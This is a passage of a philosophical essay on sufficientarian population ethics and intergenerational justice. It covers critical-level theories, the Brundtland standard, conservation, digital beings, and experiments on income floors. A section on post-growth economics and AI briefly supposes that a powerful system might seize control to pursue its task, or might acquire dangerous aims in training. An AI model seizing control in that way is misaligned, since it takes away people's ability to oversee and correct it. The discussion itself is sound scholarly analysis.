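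A usable test therefore has to tolerate some shortfall, and someone has to justify the amount. One justification is that nobody could have prevented the shortfall. Widerquist agrees that we have no duty to spend resources on suffering we cannot reduce. But this excuses only the shortfall that remains after a society has done everything possible, and by then it has given up everything above the threshold.

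A better justification for tolerating some shortfalls is that preventing them would take too much from other people. Suppose that preventing one more case, in which someone would fall 50 units short, would take a total of 10,000 units from people above the threshold. If a unit below the line counts ten times as much as a unit above it, preventing the shortfall is worth 500, and the society may reasonably decline. If it counts a thousand times as much, preventing the shortfall is worth 50,000, and the society should do it. The tolerable rate is the one at which preventing the next case would take more from others than it is worth. No rate is right for every society, since one in a million might be admirable where medicine is primitive but disgraceful where a cheap vaccine would reduce it to one in a billion.

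Another justification is based on what each person could expect in advance. If fast roads benefit everyone by one unit and carry a one-in-a-million risk of losing 200 units, the expected loss is only 0.0002 units. Everyone has good reason to take that risk, including the people who turn out to be unlucky. This justification is weaker for the airport, where the workers bear the risk and the passengers get most of the benefit, and it fails for someone born with a serious disease, who never had the better prospect. So it matters who the 100,000 are. The same rate may be tolerable if they are scattered victims of bad luck, but not if they all live in one district that everyone else has decided to neglect.

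A rate also doesn't show how many people are suffering. A society of a million with one deprived person and a society of 100 billion with 100,000 have the same rate, and may be protecting their members equally well, but the larger one contains 100,000 times as much deprivation. Knight quotes Parfit's remark that "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more", which applies to people who fall short too. If the value of good lives has a ceiling and the badness of deprived ones doesn't, even a very low rate of deprivation could make a large enough future bad overall.

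### Nobody falls short in an empty world

The surest way to prevent shortfalls is to have no people. In an empty world, it is trivially true that everyone has enough, because there is nobody who could have too little. So if a future is good enough whenever everyone in it has enough, an empty future is good enough.

This is much easier to accept as a claim about justice than as a claim about value. A society wrongs people when it leaves them without enough, and an empty world has nobody to wrong. Some sufficientarians make even stronger claims. Casal raised the problem as an objection in 2007, and Zameska accepts the implication. Zameska holds that we should first minimize the number of people below the threshold and then how far below it they are. On this view, an empty world is better than one with any number of people just below the threshold, even if all of them are glad to be alive.

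Zameska prefers this to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion extremely happy people. Utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare have to accept that conclusion. Sufficientarians can avoid it by putting the threshold well above the point at which life becomes worth living, so that everyone in the larger population falls short. Zameska is right that this is an advantage. But a view can avoid the repugnant conclusion without preferring an empty world to one full of people at 99. The average view does so by comparing populations by their average welfare, although it has other serious problems.

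In *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics*, Kyllönen sets out a version of sufficientarianism on which lives below the threshold make a population worse, while lives above it add no value. Huseby, who has defended such a view, considers the objections that billions of joyful lives would be no better than a tiny population that also had enough, and that the tiny population would be better if just one of those billions fell slightly short. In Kyllönen's example, the tiny population is two lizards basking happily in the sun, and a world with nobody in it would rank the same as theirs.

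Huseby replies that adding up welfare has worse results, because enough lives barely worth living can then make up for a great deal of misery. Kyllönen adds that the practical lesson is to help the one person who falls short, rather than to prefer the lizards. That is good advice once the billions exist, but it doesn't help someone decide whether they should exist. If the person who falls short could not be helped, the ranking would favour the lizards.

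Kyllönen also proposes a threshold for populations, which should be big enough to be viable and to support the flourishing of their present and future members. This gives a reason to worry about a population of two, but it is hard to see how it counts against a population of zero, which has no members to support.

### Critical-level sufficientarianism

To rank an empty world below a good one, a sufficientarian has to give some lives positive value. In *Critical‐level Sufficientarianism*, Kamaga, Cato and Bossert (2021) do this by counting gains above the threshold as well as losses below it. They also use a concept from population ethics, the critical level, which is the level of lifetime welfare at which adding a person makes a world neither better nor worse. In this version of their theory, the critical level equals the threshold.

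Let u be a list of everyone's welfare, uᵢ the welfare of person i, and θ (theta) the threshold. The function g converts welfare into moral value. It always rises as people become better off, but below the threshold it rises more and more slowly, so that benefits count for more when they go to the worse off. The rule uses two sums:

B(u) = Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(θ)], for everyone with uᵢ < θ

A(u) = Σ [g(uᵢ) − g(θ)], for everyone with uᵢ ≥ θ

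World u is at least as good as world v if and only if:

B(u) > B(v), or B(u) = B(v) and A(u) ≥ A(v)

B measures deprivation and is never positive. The rule compares worlds by B first and uses A only to break ties, so it gives lexical priority to people below the threshold. Suppose that θ is 100 and g(uᵢ) = uᵢ from 100 upwards.

| World | B | A | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion people at 110 | 0 | 1 trillion | 1 |
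| 1,000 people at 110 | 0 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 billion people, one at 99 and the rest at 110 | Below 0 | Almost 1 trillion | 4 |

The theory ranks only worlds with at least one person in them. A natural extension is to set both sums to zero for the empty world, since adding someone exactly at the threshold changes neither sum.

The rule solves half of the problem. A small world in which everyone has more than enough now ranks above an empty one, and a vast world ranks above both. But the vast world ranks last if even one of its 100 billion people is a single unit short, so almost any real population of that size would still rank below an empty world.

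It also favours numbers over quality among people who have enough. A thousand people at 1,000 give A a value of 900,000, while 100 billion people at 101 give it a value of 100 billion. The larger population ranks higher, although each of its members barely has enough.

*Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2021) lets the critical level differ from the threshold. If the critical level is α (alpha), each person at or above the threshold now contributes g(uᵢ) − g(α) to A. With α at 150, the thousand people at 1,000 give A a value of 850,000, and the 100 billion people at 101 give it a value of minus 4.9 trillion, so the smaller, better-off population now ranks higher. But a thousand people at 110 score minus 40,000, and 100 billion of them score minus 4 trillion. Both populations rank below the empty world, which scores zero, although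 everyone in them has enough.

The threshold determines who has priority among the people in a world, while the critical level determines which extra people would make that world better. The critical level cancels out of a comparison between two worlds with the same number of people at or above the threshold.

The critical level can't be lower than the threshold, at least if it is the same for every population. Suppose it were 90, and we added someone at 95, still below the threshold, to a world where some people fell short. Her life would count as an improvement to the group below the threshold, which has lexical priority. Adding her at 95 would then be better than adding her at 110, where she would not belong to that group. This can't be right, because she is better off at 110 and nobody else is worse off.

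Whether these theories avoid the repugnant conclusion depends on both levels. If a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it, a threshold of 100 avoids the repugnant conclusion but leads to what Gustaf Arrhenius called the sadistic conclusion, that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones. Three people at 50 have a total shortfall of 150, while one person at −10 has a shortfall of 110. Without extra weight for the worse off, it would be better to add the one person with a bad life than the three with good lives. With the extra weight, the same result follows if there are enough people at 50.

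Bossert and colleagues prove that their theories escape both conclusions only when the threshold is exactly 0 and the critical level is above 0. But a threshold of 0 means that people have enough as soon as their lives are not bad for them, which abandons most of what Frankfurt and his successors meant by "enough". Zameska objects to this threshold because the point of sufficientarianism was that people should have good enough lives.

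### Adding people who have enough

Lexical priority also ranks the vast world with one shortfall below the empty one. Suppose we instead add weighted gains and losses, and compare an empty world with the earlier future in which one person in a million falls short. If the 100,000 people who fall short are at 50 and everyone else is at 110, the total shortfall is 5 million units and the gains above the threshold come to almost a trillion. A unit below the threshold would have to count about 200,000 times as much as a unit above it for the empty world to be as good. Few people would choose so high a weight, and with a weight of a thousand the populated world is far better.

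The weighted view also has the troubling implication that enough comfortable people can make up for any amount of deprivation. With a weight of a thousand, slightly more than ten trillion people at 110 would outweigh a billion at 0. Those who find this intolerable will be drawn back towards lexical priority, and so towards preferring the empty world.

Some people don't think the empty world is a problem. Knutsson holds that adding beings never in itself makes things better, and that the best possible population size is zero. He denies that there is any positive welfare to set against suffering. His view is consistent, but it implies that there is nothing good about a flourishing life beyond its freedom from suffering, and most sufficientarians would reject that implication.

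Some positions fall between wanting as many people as possible and being content with none. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025), in *Population ethics with thresholds*, propose rules that can leave populations of different sizes unranked unless the difference in value is large enough. Their thresholds are margins for comparing populations, not levels at which people have enough. Under such a rule, a world of 100 billion people might be neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as a world of one billion.

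Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, contrasts two explanations of why human extinction would be so bad. The first is that it would prevent an enormous number of flourishing lives. The second is that humanity is itself valuable, and we have reason to conserve it, much as we might conserve an old forest without wanting to plant trees everywhere. Someone who accepts only the second can think it terrible if the last billion people die out, without thinking that 100 billion people would be better than one billion. But the second explanation only gives us reason to preserve something that already exists, so it gives no reason to regret a world that never had anyone in it.

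## Leaving enough for later generations: the Brundtland standard

Governments already use a standard for the future that requires only that people have enough. In 1987 *Our Common Future*, the report of a United Nations commission chaired by Norway's prime minister, Gro Harlem Brundtland, defined sustainable development as meeting present needs "without compromising the ability of future generations to meet their own needs". On a literal reading, a future meets this standard if people now have what they need and later people can get what they need, even if that future is unequal or no better than the present.

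Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, calls this Brundtland's sufficientarianism and compares it with rival rules. He asks what each rule allows a generation to do with the capital it inherits, which includes technology, institutions and culture as well as nature. Suppose the population is constant, a generation inherits 300 units per person, and 100 per person would meet everyone's needs.

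| Rule | What the generation must leave, per person |
|---|---|
| Brundtland formula | At least 100 |
| Pass on what you received | At least 300 |
| Utilitarianism | More than 300, as long as investment pays |
| Gosseries's egalitarianism, once just institutions exist | 300 and normally no more |

The formula lets this generation use up two-thirds of its inheritance, or save for richer descendants when the surplus could have gone to its own worst-off members. Because of the second problem, Gosseries would normally forbid saving too. He admits that these objections will persuade only people who already accept his kind of egalitarianism.

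The commission wanted more than its formula requires. It asked for fairness within each generation as well as between generations, and for everyone to have a chance at "a better life" beyond basic needs. It also wanted people to use up oil and minerals in a way that closes off as few future options as possible. So the report as a whole isn't purely sufficientarian, even though its formula is a sufficiency test.

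### Why sufficiency appeals across generations

A bag of seed can be eaten now or sown for a larger harvest later. Utilitarians who want the largest total welfare over all generations will tell early generations to sow. Since nobody knows which generation will be the last, the sacrifice may never end.

Casal points out that there could be more than a billion future people for each person alive now, so the living can easily be "outvoted". If we add up gains, I could hardly refuse a sacrifice that gave each of a billion people a thousandth of a unit of benefit, because the total would be a million units. Under the priority view, I would have to give up even more if those people were poorer than I am. Under sufficiency, I owe them nothing further once they have enough. If they will fall short, I may still owe them a great deal, though most versions wouldn't require me to drop below the threshold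 to give others trivial gains.

Equality has different problems as a standard for what to leave later generations. Inequality among contemporaries can lead to domination, exploitation and crime, but it is less likely to do so between people who live centuries apart. Also, nobody can calculate an equal share without knowing how many people there will be.

Sufficiency doesn't entirely escape that last problem. At 100 units each, ten billion people need a trillion units and 100 billion people need ten trillion. Casal raises this problem for the Brundtland formula, arguing that a shrinking population could satisfy it while wrecking most of nature, and that an endlessly growing population could never satisfy it. She proposes a duty to leave enough for enough people, meaning a population large enough to carry on what is valuable about humanity. That duty requires a view about the value of adding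 people, which the formula doesn't supply.

Sufficiency has a clearer advantage with the non-identity problem. Suppose we deplete resources for a century. The policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who later live with the results would never have existed without it. If their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that we made them worse off. Meyer and Roser (2009), in *Enough for the Future*, reply with a threshold conception of harm, on which we can harm people by causing them to exist below a certain level, even though they would otherwise not have existed.

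The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a harm that falls outside this conception. A thief steals a wealthy man's new convertible. The owner stays far above any plausible threshold, but the thief has surely harmed him. One solution is to count an act as harmful if it either leaves someone below the threshold or makes an existing person worse off than he would otherwise have been.

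That resolves the convertible case, but it doesn't help future people who have enough. Suppose using up resources leads to a future in which everyone is at 110, and conserving them would have led to different people, all at 1,000. Nobody in the first future is below a threshold of 100, and nobody in it would have been better off if we had conserved, so we have harmed no one on either conception.

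An egalitarian could try to avoid this by setting the threshold at the level people enjoy today. But then the standard would depend on how rich we happen to be, and we would need a further reason to think that others are owed our level. A more promising response is to admit that harm isn't the only thing that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that we may have reasons to want later people to live far above the threshold even if they have no right to it. The non-identity problem therefore helps to explain why later people might have no complaint once they have enough, but it doesn't show that the difference between 110 and 1,000 is unimportant.

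### Whales and waterholes

Casal distinguishes two views that both require present and future people to have enough. Under Conservative Sufficiency, people may transform nature for their own benefit as long as everyone has enough, and no principle such as equality or priority limits what they do with the proceeds. This view applies Frankfurt's negative thesis across generations. Under Conservationist Sufficiency, which Casal defends, damaging nature is justified only while it is needed to prevent human deprivation.

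Casal's example against the first view is Brundtland's later support for Norwegian whaling despite an international moratorium. Brundtland saw no inconsistency, because enough whales would survive. Casal agrees that the whaling was consistent with the formula, since later people could meet their needs without whales. But Norwegians didn't need whale meat either, and the whales had an interest in staying alive. The whaling is harder to reconcile with the 1987 report, which bases conservation partly on a "moral obligation to other living beings".

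Casal borrows an argument from Thomas Aquinas to explain why need matters so much. A starving man may take another person's bread, because his need releases him from the duty to respect property. Once he has eaten enough, the duty applies again. Similarly, people who need land for food may clear a forest, but people who already have plenty can't appeal to need.

So reaching the threshold changes what people may do, as well as how much it matters to benefit them. Suppose that draining a marsh would do 5 units of damage and give 100 units of benefit to a town where everyone already has enough. If benefits above the threshold have a tenth of their usual weight, they still count for 10, which outweighs the damage, so the town should drain the marsh. On a strict conservationist view, the town is not allowed to drain it, because nobody needs the benefit.

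How strict the view should be is a further question, and Casal describes three versions:

- Maximal Conservationism tells people who have enough to conserve as much as possible. It was wrong to exterminate the dodo even in the seventeenth century, when nature was abundant, because nobody needed to.
- Minimal Conservationism forbids unnecessary damage only until enough of nature is secure. On this version, killing the dodos wasn't wrong, because the environmental crisis hadn't begun.
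- Moderate Conservationism goes on to weigh further damage against its benefits, and asks for better reasons as a resource becomes scarcer. Culinary curiosity about the dodo was not a good enough reason.

The moderate version seems best, because some gains above the threshold are large. It would be strange to forbid a new laboratory that would destroy one ordinary meadow and give people who already have enough another twenty healthy years. But once we weigh such gains against damage, we need to know how much the gains matter, and we can't work that out from the idea of "enough".

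Two of Casal's own arguments work only if benefits to people who already have enough still count. She objects that the conservative view would let a single generation take everything later people might have used to live better than well enough. She also argues that a billion future people's interest in a world with whales must outweigh some present people's taste for whale meat, however weak each future person's claim is. Letting many weak claims outweigh those of fewer people is also what makes utilitarianism so demanding, but it is easier to accept here because the losers give up only a luxury.

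Her view is also compatible with Widerquist's point that some people will always fall short. She requires only "adequate protection" against deprivation, and she usually asks whether particular damage is necessary to end deprivation. Whaling for luxury meat fails that test even while millions of people are poor.

### When accumulation may stop

John Stuart Mill argued in 1848 that rich societies could stop growing. Britain had almost 28 million people, which he thought ample for cooperation and company, and he saw little reason to want more. He doubted that the machines invented so far had lightened anyone's daily work. He thought they had instead allowed a larger population to live "the same life of drudgery and imprisonment" and some manufacturers to make fortunes.

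Mill recommended a stationary state, in which population and capital stay constant, and he thought people should choose it long before scarcity forced it on them. He didn't see it as a sacrifice, because with nobody poor or struggling to get ahead, people would have time for ideas, art, company and unspoiled countryside, and they could improve what he called the Art of Living.

John Rawls gave a different reason why a generation may stop saving. It must save while its society is too poor to sustain just institutions, but once those are secure it may stop, provided it passes on at least the equivalent of what it received. He also thought that a good society doesn't need great wealth, which past some point is "a meaningless distraction at best". Casal applies Rawls's phrase "a target and a cutoff point" to sufficiency in general. But Rawls's own target is just institutions rather than personal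 comfort, and his rule against running down the inheritance is stricter than the Brundtland formula.

Casal cites Mill in support of the maximal version of Conservationism and Rawls in support of a minimal or moderate one. Both support the claim that a rich society can be just without producing more, but neither gives much support to the idea that better lives stop mattering at the threshold. Mill wanted people to stop accumulating goods because he expected their lives to improve in other ways. He would presumably have accepted the future in which everyone is at 1,000, provided that reaching it didn't require building factories all over the countryside.

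In developing countries, however, the Brundtland commission wanted incomes per head to grow by at least 3 percent a year. In its example, a country where half the people are poor would take 18 to 24 years to cut that share to a tenth at 3 percent growth, and 51 to 70 years at 1 percent. The shorter time in each case requires some redistribution from the richest fifth. Mill could agree with the commission's call for growth, because he addressed his argument to countries that had already developed enough.

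### Can technology replace nature?

Someone might object that nature is only one means of production among others, so a smaller forest doesn't matter if better technology lets people do more with less. Casal answers first that animals aren't means of production at all. Leaving enough whales alive doesn't excuse killing the others, any more than leaving enough children alive would excuse killing children.

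She also has a reply for people who care only about humans. Early settlers in Mexico who found that their predecessors had needlessly polluted the natural waterholes would have a strong complaint. They would have no comparable complaint if nobody had left them ready-made axes.

The example is persuasive about the waterholes, but it compares damaging something with failing to make something. If the predecessors had inherited a thousand axes and smashed them for fun, the settlers could complain about that too. So the case seems to support a rule against needless destruction of anything valuable, rather than a special rule for nature. Casal's more practical reason for singling nature out is that people pass on buildings and know-how without trying, while conservation takes deliberate effort.

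A gloomier critic says the environmental crisis is already so bad that later people won't have enough, so there will be no surplus and a rule about what to do with one is useless. Casal replies that the outcome still depends on what people do, and that thresholds matter most under extreme scarcity, when equal shares might kill everyone. She adds that there is usually more than one way to meet a human need, and that some ways do far less harm to other species. This last reply is the best because it holds even if the critic is right about the future.

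### Who must have enough?

In both of Casal's views, "everyone" means every human being. Conservationism limits what people may do to animals, but a person's need can still justify harming one. We might instead apply the threshold to animals too, so that a future isn't good enough until they also have enough.

We would then need a threshold that suits animals. As Davies notes, most animals can't form detailed life plans, so a standard based on autonomy doesn't fit. Every mouse would fall below Crisp's threshold of eighty good years. A threshold based on needs is more promising, since a whale or a mouse can lack food or shelter much as a person can.

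The present world fails badly by any such standard. Moorhouse and MacAskill, writing for Forethought, say that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, and that their suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Ending human poverty alone would not make such a world acceptable.

Wild animals raise a harder problem. Casal defends wilderness partly for the sake of the animals in it, but many animals in a healthy forest starve or die young. Someone who thinks each animal must have enough therefore has a reason to interfere with the forest, perhaps drastically, while a conservationist wants to keep it as it is. Anyone who applies a sufficiency test to animals has to decide whether it protects individual animals or their habitats.

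Digital beings may one day raise the question on a larger scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill think they could far outnumber biological beings, and that people might own them as they now own software. The beings might suffer, which should fail any sufficiency test. But Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that the beings might avoid suffering and still be much worse off than they could have been. If a trillion digital workers were at 110 and could have been at 1,000 with few extra resources, they would all have enough but would still have missed out on most of what the future could have offered them.

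Some of their other worries are about wrongs that a welfare threshold would miss. Owning a being with moral status might be wrong even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. If death is bad in itself, it might be bad to stop running such a being, or to change its weights (the numbers that determine how it thinks) too much. A threshold like Axelsen and Nielsen's, which includes political freedom, would rule out the ownership but not necessarily the deaths.

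Society could also make the opposite mistake by giving digital beings full voting rights. If they multiplied quickly, they would soon outnumber human voters and control most of how society runs. Each human would still have an equal vote, and so might have enough influence by Axelsen and Nielsen's standard. But Moorhouse and MacAskill say that, on views that give special importance to human values, almost everything worthwhile might be lost.

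Fast copying would also make the Brundtland formula much harder to apply. A society might have plenty for everyone one day and too little the next because someone had made a billion copies overnight. Casal argues that anyone who takes the duty to provide enough seriously can't be indifferent to "the needless multiplication of claimants". She is writing about human births, but her argument applies at least as strongly to beings that can be made in seconds.

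### Post-growth economics and advanced AI

Some economists now argue that aiming for enough would also make AI safer. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) start from post-growth economics, a group of views that reject growth in national income as a goal for wealthy countries. They want an economy that aims to provide enough for everyone within the planet's environmental limits. They argue that artificial general intelligence is likely to be much more dangerous if companies develop it in an economy that pursues endless growth.

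O'Neill and colleagues borrow the economist Kate Raworth's picture of a sustainable economy as a doughnut. People in the hole lack necessities such as food or education, and an economy beyond the outer edge does too much environmental damage. The aim is to stay between the two. They call this satisficing, by which they mean meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme.

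Their policies include caps on energy and computing power, non-profit ownership of the main AI laboratories, and perhaps an international research body like CERN, the European physics laboratory. They prefer AI tools for particular problems to agents that make decisions for people. They would also guarantee jobs and have communities decide together how much is enough.

Part of the argument is that companies racing for profit have reasons to neglect safety, and O'Neill and colleagues reasonably expect less of this if companies no longer seek profit. But governments can race for military advantage without seeking profit, and a country that gave up growth on its own would not stop its rivals. The international body would help more with military rivalry than the change in economic goals would.

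Another part of the argument, about what an AI would want, is weaker. The claim is that developing general AI in a growth economy would train it to pursue growth. But a company that wants to grow doesn't have to give its AI that goal. It may train the system to predict text, or to complete tasks that people then grade. The system could pick up dangerous aims during this training, but that could also happen in a non-profit laboratory.

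The authors also find it "harder to imagine" a disaster if an AI's task is to get everyone into the doughnut than if it is to maximize national income. That is true, since the doughnut at least includes people's needs. But a powerful system might still seize control to make sure everyone stays above the minimum. That risk depends on how the system pursues its task, which an economic goal doesn't determine.

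The paper offers little direct evidence that the risks would be lower. Its comparison of 417 occupations suggests that AI now threatens satisfying jobs as well as tedious ones, which matters for how people will find meaning but not for whether they will keep control of AI. When O'Neill and colleagues explain why a post-growth economy would be safer, they mostly list its features, such as less racing and technology guided by social benefit. An economy with those features probably would be safer, but it is harder to show that giving up growth would produce them, and the paper doesn't test that.

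Several of the policies could still be good. A cap on computing power might slow a dangerous race, and tools might be easier to control than agents. People who want a future far above the threshold have as much reason to support such measures as people who would settle for enough, because a catastrophe would ruin either future. The two groups would disagree about the costs. O'Neill and colleagues accept that AI could bring medical breakthroughs that greatly improve human health. If caps delayed those breakthroughs by ten years, many of the people who lost out would already have had enough, and someone would have to decide how much their loss counts.

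## Groups choosing a guaranteed minimum: what experiments show

Crisp and Cholewa had opposite intuitions about the same case of fine wine. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) describes the best-known attempt to find out what people other than philosophers think about such questions. Small groups of students chose a rule for distributing income before any of them knew what their own income would be.

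### Five students and four rules

The idea for these experiments comes from a dispute between John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. Both thought that people who didn't know their own position would choose fairly, but Rawls expected them to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, and Harsanyi expected them to maximize average utility. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) first tested Rawls's prediction in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*.

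Each group had five students, who began with a practice problem about yearly household incomes. The percentages below are the chances of landing in each income class. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) gives them in its restatement of the design, and the averages follow from them.

| Income class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
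| High (5%) | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high (10%) | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium (50%) | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low (25%) | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low (10%) | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $20,750 | $19,150 | $19,850 | $18,050 |

The students considered four rules:

- Maximize the lowest income, which selects distribution 4.
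- Maximize the average income, which selects distribution 1.
- Maximize the average among distributions in which nobody falls below a chosen floor. A floor of $14,000 selects distribution 3.
- Maximize the average among distributions in which the gap between richest and poorest stays within a chosen limit. A limit of $15,000 selects distribution 2.

After passing a test on the rules, students in the basic version made four choices on their own. They drew slips from a bag to learn their income class, and received a dollar for every $10,000 of income. The group then spent about 25 minutes on average discussing which rule to adopt, and could propose its own. It could adopt a rule only by a unanimous secret ballot. If it couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

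Frohlich and Oppenheimer report 98 experiments at four universities in Canada, the United States and Poland. In some, a majority could decide, and in others the experimenters imposed a rule. Of the 81 groups that chose a rule, 63 (78 percent) decided to maximize average income with a guaranteed floor. Ten maximized the average with no floor, seven limited the income gap, and only one maximized the lowest income.

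In the Polish experiments, run by Lissowski, Tyszka and Okrasa, seven of the 19 groups failed to agree, and nine of the other twelve chose a floor. The disagreements are probably weak evidence about Polish ideas of justice, because the groups had to vote after five minutes and couldn't resume their discussion after a deadlock. *Reflective equilibrium in practice and model selection* (Inoue, Shimizu and colleagues, 2024) cites later studies by Bruner, and by Bruner and Lindauer, as further replications.

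The groups agreed much less about how high the floor should be. Each had to name a figure, and the 61 that gave a simple dollar amount chose floors from $2,000 to $24,000. The mean was almost $20,000 in Warsaw but between $10,000 and $11,500 at each North American university, just above a notional poverty line of $10,000. Students argued about what poor people need, what earners are entitled to keep, and whether a high floor would discourage work. Location and the members' general attitudes to redistribution together accounted for 57 percent of the variation. The experiments therefore support having a minimum without identifying a shared idea of "enough".

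### What the favoured rule implies

If the floor is set at 100, both of the earlier futures pass, since everyone is at 110 in one and at 1,000 in the other. The favoured rule then selects the flourishing future, because it has the higher average. The rule combines an absolute guarantee with maximizing the average and doesn't discount gains above the floor, so it fits the weaker version of the negative thesis and contradicts the stronger one.

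One student said that everyone should have the basic things, adding "After that I don't really care". But many others cared a good deal about what happened above the floor. They wanted people to be able to get rich, and some expected to be rich themselves, so they disliked limiting the gap.

It is also unclear how much the result supports a threshold, because the list of rules didn't include a weighted priority view. The only rule that gave priority to the worst off ignored everyone else. Someone who thinks an extra dollar counts a quarter as much when its recipient has twice the income would choose distribution 3 in the practice problem, the same one a floor of $14,000 selects. They might well vote for a floor as the closest rule available. The students were free to propose a priority rule, but they would have had to invent it during the discussion.

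Participants may also have wanted insurance. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who pointed out that people insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, not because they always try to make the worst outcome as good as possible. *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) reports another laboratory experiment, in which most participants seemed to favour redistribution as insurance against their own bad luck rather than for equity. Frohlich and Oppenheimer would reply that a self-interested person who might end up in any position has to consider every position. That is true, but her choice also depends on how much she dislikes risk, which isn't obviously relevant to fairness.

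Of the 76 groups that were required to decide unanimously and did so, only 20 adopted a rule that every member personally preferred. The experimenters also tried raising the apparent stakes, presenting payments as losses, and removing all mention of justice. None of these changes significantly affected the floor, but each test compared only three to seven groups per condition, so it could have detected only a large effect.

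### A jump at the need threshold

A better test for a threshold is to tell people where it is and see whether their judgments change there. Weiss, Bauer and Traub (2017) did this in *Needs as reference points* with 116 participants in Hamburg, nearly all students. They imagined a region where only the state could provide housing and every household would get the same amount of space. They rated how just each of eleven amounts would be, from 0 to 2,000 units, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. About half the participants read that a household needs 1,000 units for a decent life.

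Among those participants, the average rating rose from about 27 percent at 800 units to about 70 percent at 1,000, and rose more slowly after that. Among participants who had read nothing about needs, ratings rose in almost a straight line.

The scale could explain part of the slowdown above 1,000, since a rating of 70 can rise by only 30 points. But participants also compared neighbouring amounts in pairs, with a fresh scale for each pair, and the pattern was similar. The step up to 1,000 units made the biggest difference, and every later step still counted as an improvement.

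This seems to support the shift thesis, since the value of further housing changes sharply at the threshold. It fits less well with versions of sufficientarianism that give priority to the worst off below the threshold, because participants saw the least improvement in the first few hundred units. Suppose two households have 800 units each, and we add up the average ratings. Moving 200 units from one to the other would count as an improvement, because the household that reaches 1,000 gains 43 points and the other loses at most 27. Upward transfers of this kind are a problem for the headcount claim.

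People don't seem to reason this way when they can see who loses. In a second study, 117 new participants rated equal and unequal distributions of housing among four households. When every household was below the threshold, they rated more equal distributions as more just, even though concentrating the housing could have brought some households closer to having enough. But they minded the inequality less if they knew about the unmet needs. Weiss and colleagues find this troubling, because taking from those with less seems worse when they are also in need.

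When every household was above the threshold, telling participants about needs made no detectable difference to how unjust they found inequality. Someone who accepted the negative thesis should have stopped objecting to the inequality on learning that everyone had enough.

Weiss and colleagues suggest that the need level works as a reference point, much as people judge a sum of money as a gain or loss compared with what they expected. If so, the jump may reflect a general habit of judgment rather than an insight into justice. Researchers could test this by giving participants an equally prominent number unrelated to need, such as the average size of a home, and checking whether the ratings jump there too. The instructions also told participants that a decent life was impossible below 1,000 units, so they were unlikely to ignore the figure.

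Later work suggests that the kind of need matters. *Hot Off The Press* (Bauer, 2025) summarizes a series of such studies and reports that people give most importance to survival needs, followed by needs for a decent life, belonging and autonomy. By that ranking, Ruth's lack of political influence would probably be less urgent than her neighbour's illness. People also consider responsibility. In *Equal Deeds, Different Needs* (2020), 400 people from a quota sample of the German population divided a good between two people who had contributed equally. On average they gave more to the needier person, but the extra share was smaller if that person was responsible for needing more.

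### Sufficiency against priority in Japan

Inoue and colleagues compared sufficiency and priority directly in an online survey of 2,707 people in Japan in March 2022. Each respondent saw charts of two societies, each with two people and the same total income. Income was equal in one society and unequal in the other, and respondents said which they preferred and how strongly. Every chart had a line at 2.5 million yen a year for a "barely healthy and cultured life" and another at 4 million for a healthy and cultured one. Ten versions of the question placed the incomes differently around these lines.

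Respondents generally preferred equality, including when equal shares would put both people above the upper line and unequal shares would leave one above it and the other below the lower line. But when both people were above the upper line in both societies (the survey's version of the Beverly Hills case), more respondents chose the unequal society than the equal one. That result is odd for both theories, because a sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis should be indifferent between the two societies, and a prioritarian should choose equality if extra money benefits people less the richer they are.

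Inoue and colleagues compared the theories across all ten versions by building a statistical model of each theory and scoring it with the Akaike Information Criterion, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalizes extra variables. Lower scores are better. The priority model scored 9,595.4 and the sufficiency model 9,598.4, so sufficiency did no better than priority, and neither model explained the answers well.

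The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the priority model recorded incomes only as below, between or above the two lines. A real prioritarian would care about differences within each band and wouldn't need the lines. The two societies in each pair also had the same total income, so the survey couldn't show whether respondents would want more for people who already had enough.

### A coin toss for a better life

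We have only casual evidence about much larger gains. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) mentions straw polls in which people were generally unwilling to accept a 50 percent chance of death for an equal chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. It gives no sample size, percentages or exact wording.

Suppose death counts as 0 and the rest of a person's present life counts as 1. If she maximizes expected value and turns down the gamble, she must value the far better life at less than 2. If she has forty good years left, an endless life of bliss would then be worth less to her than eighty such years. More likely, she is afraid of dying, dislikes large risks or doesn't want to abandon her children. Forethought acknowledges that the desire not to die could distort the answers.

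Another thought experiment in the same article involves no gamble. We choose between ten years as good as the best experiences of our lives and three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Anyone who prefers the ten good years seems to think that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best they have had, since ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days. But they could still think it a hundred times as good. So even if we take these intuitions at face value, they don't suggest that gains far above the threshold are small. Forethought adds that we may be unable to imagine such experiences, and that we didn't evolve to have the best ones possible.

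### From small sums to whole futures

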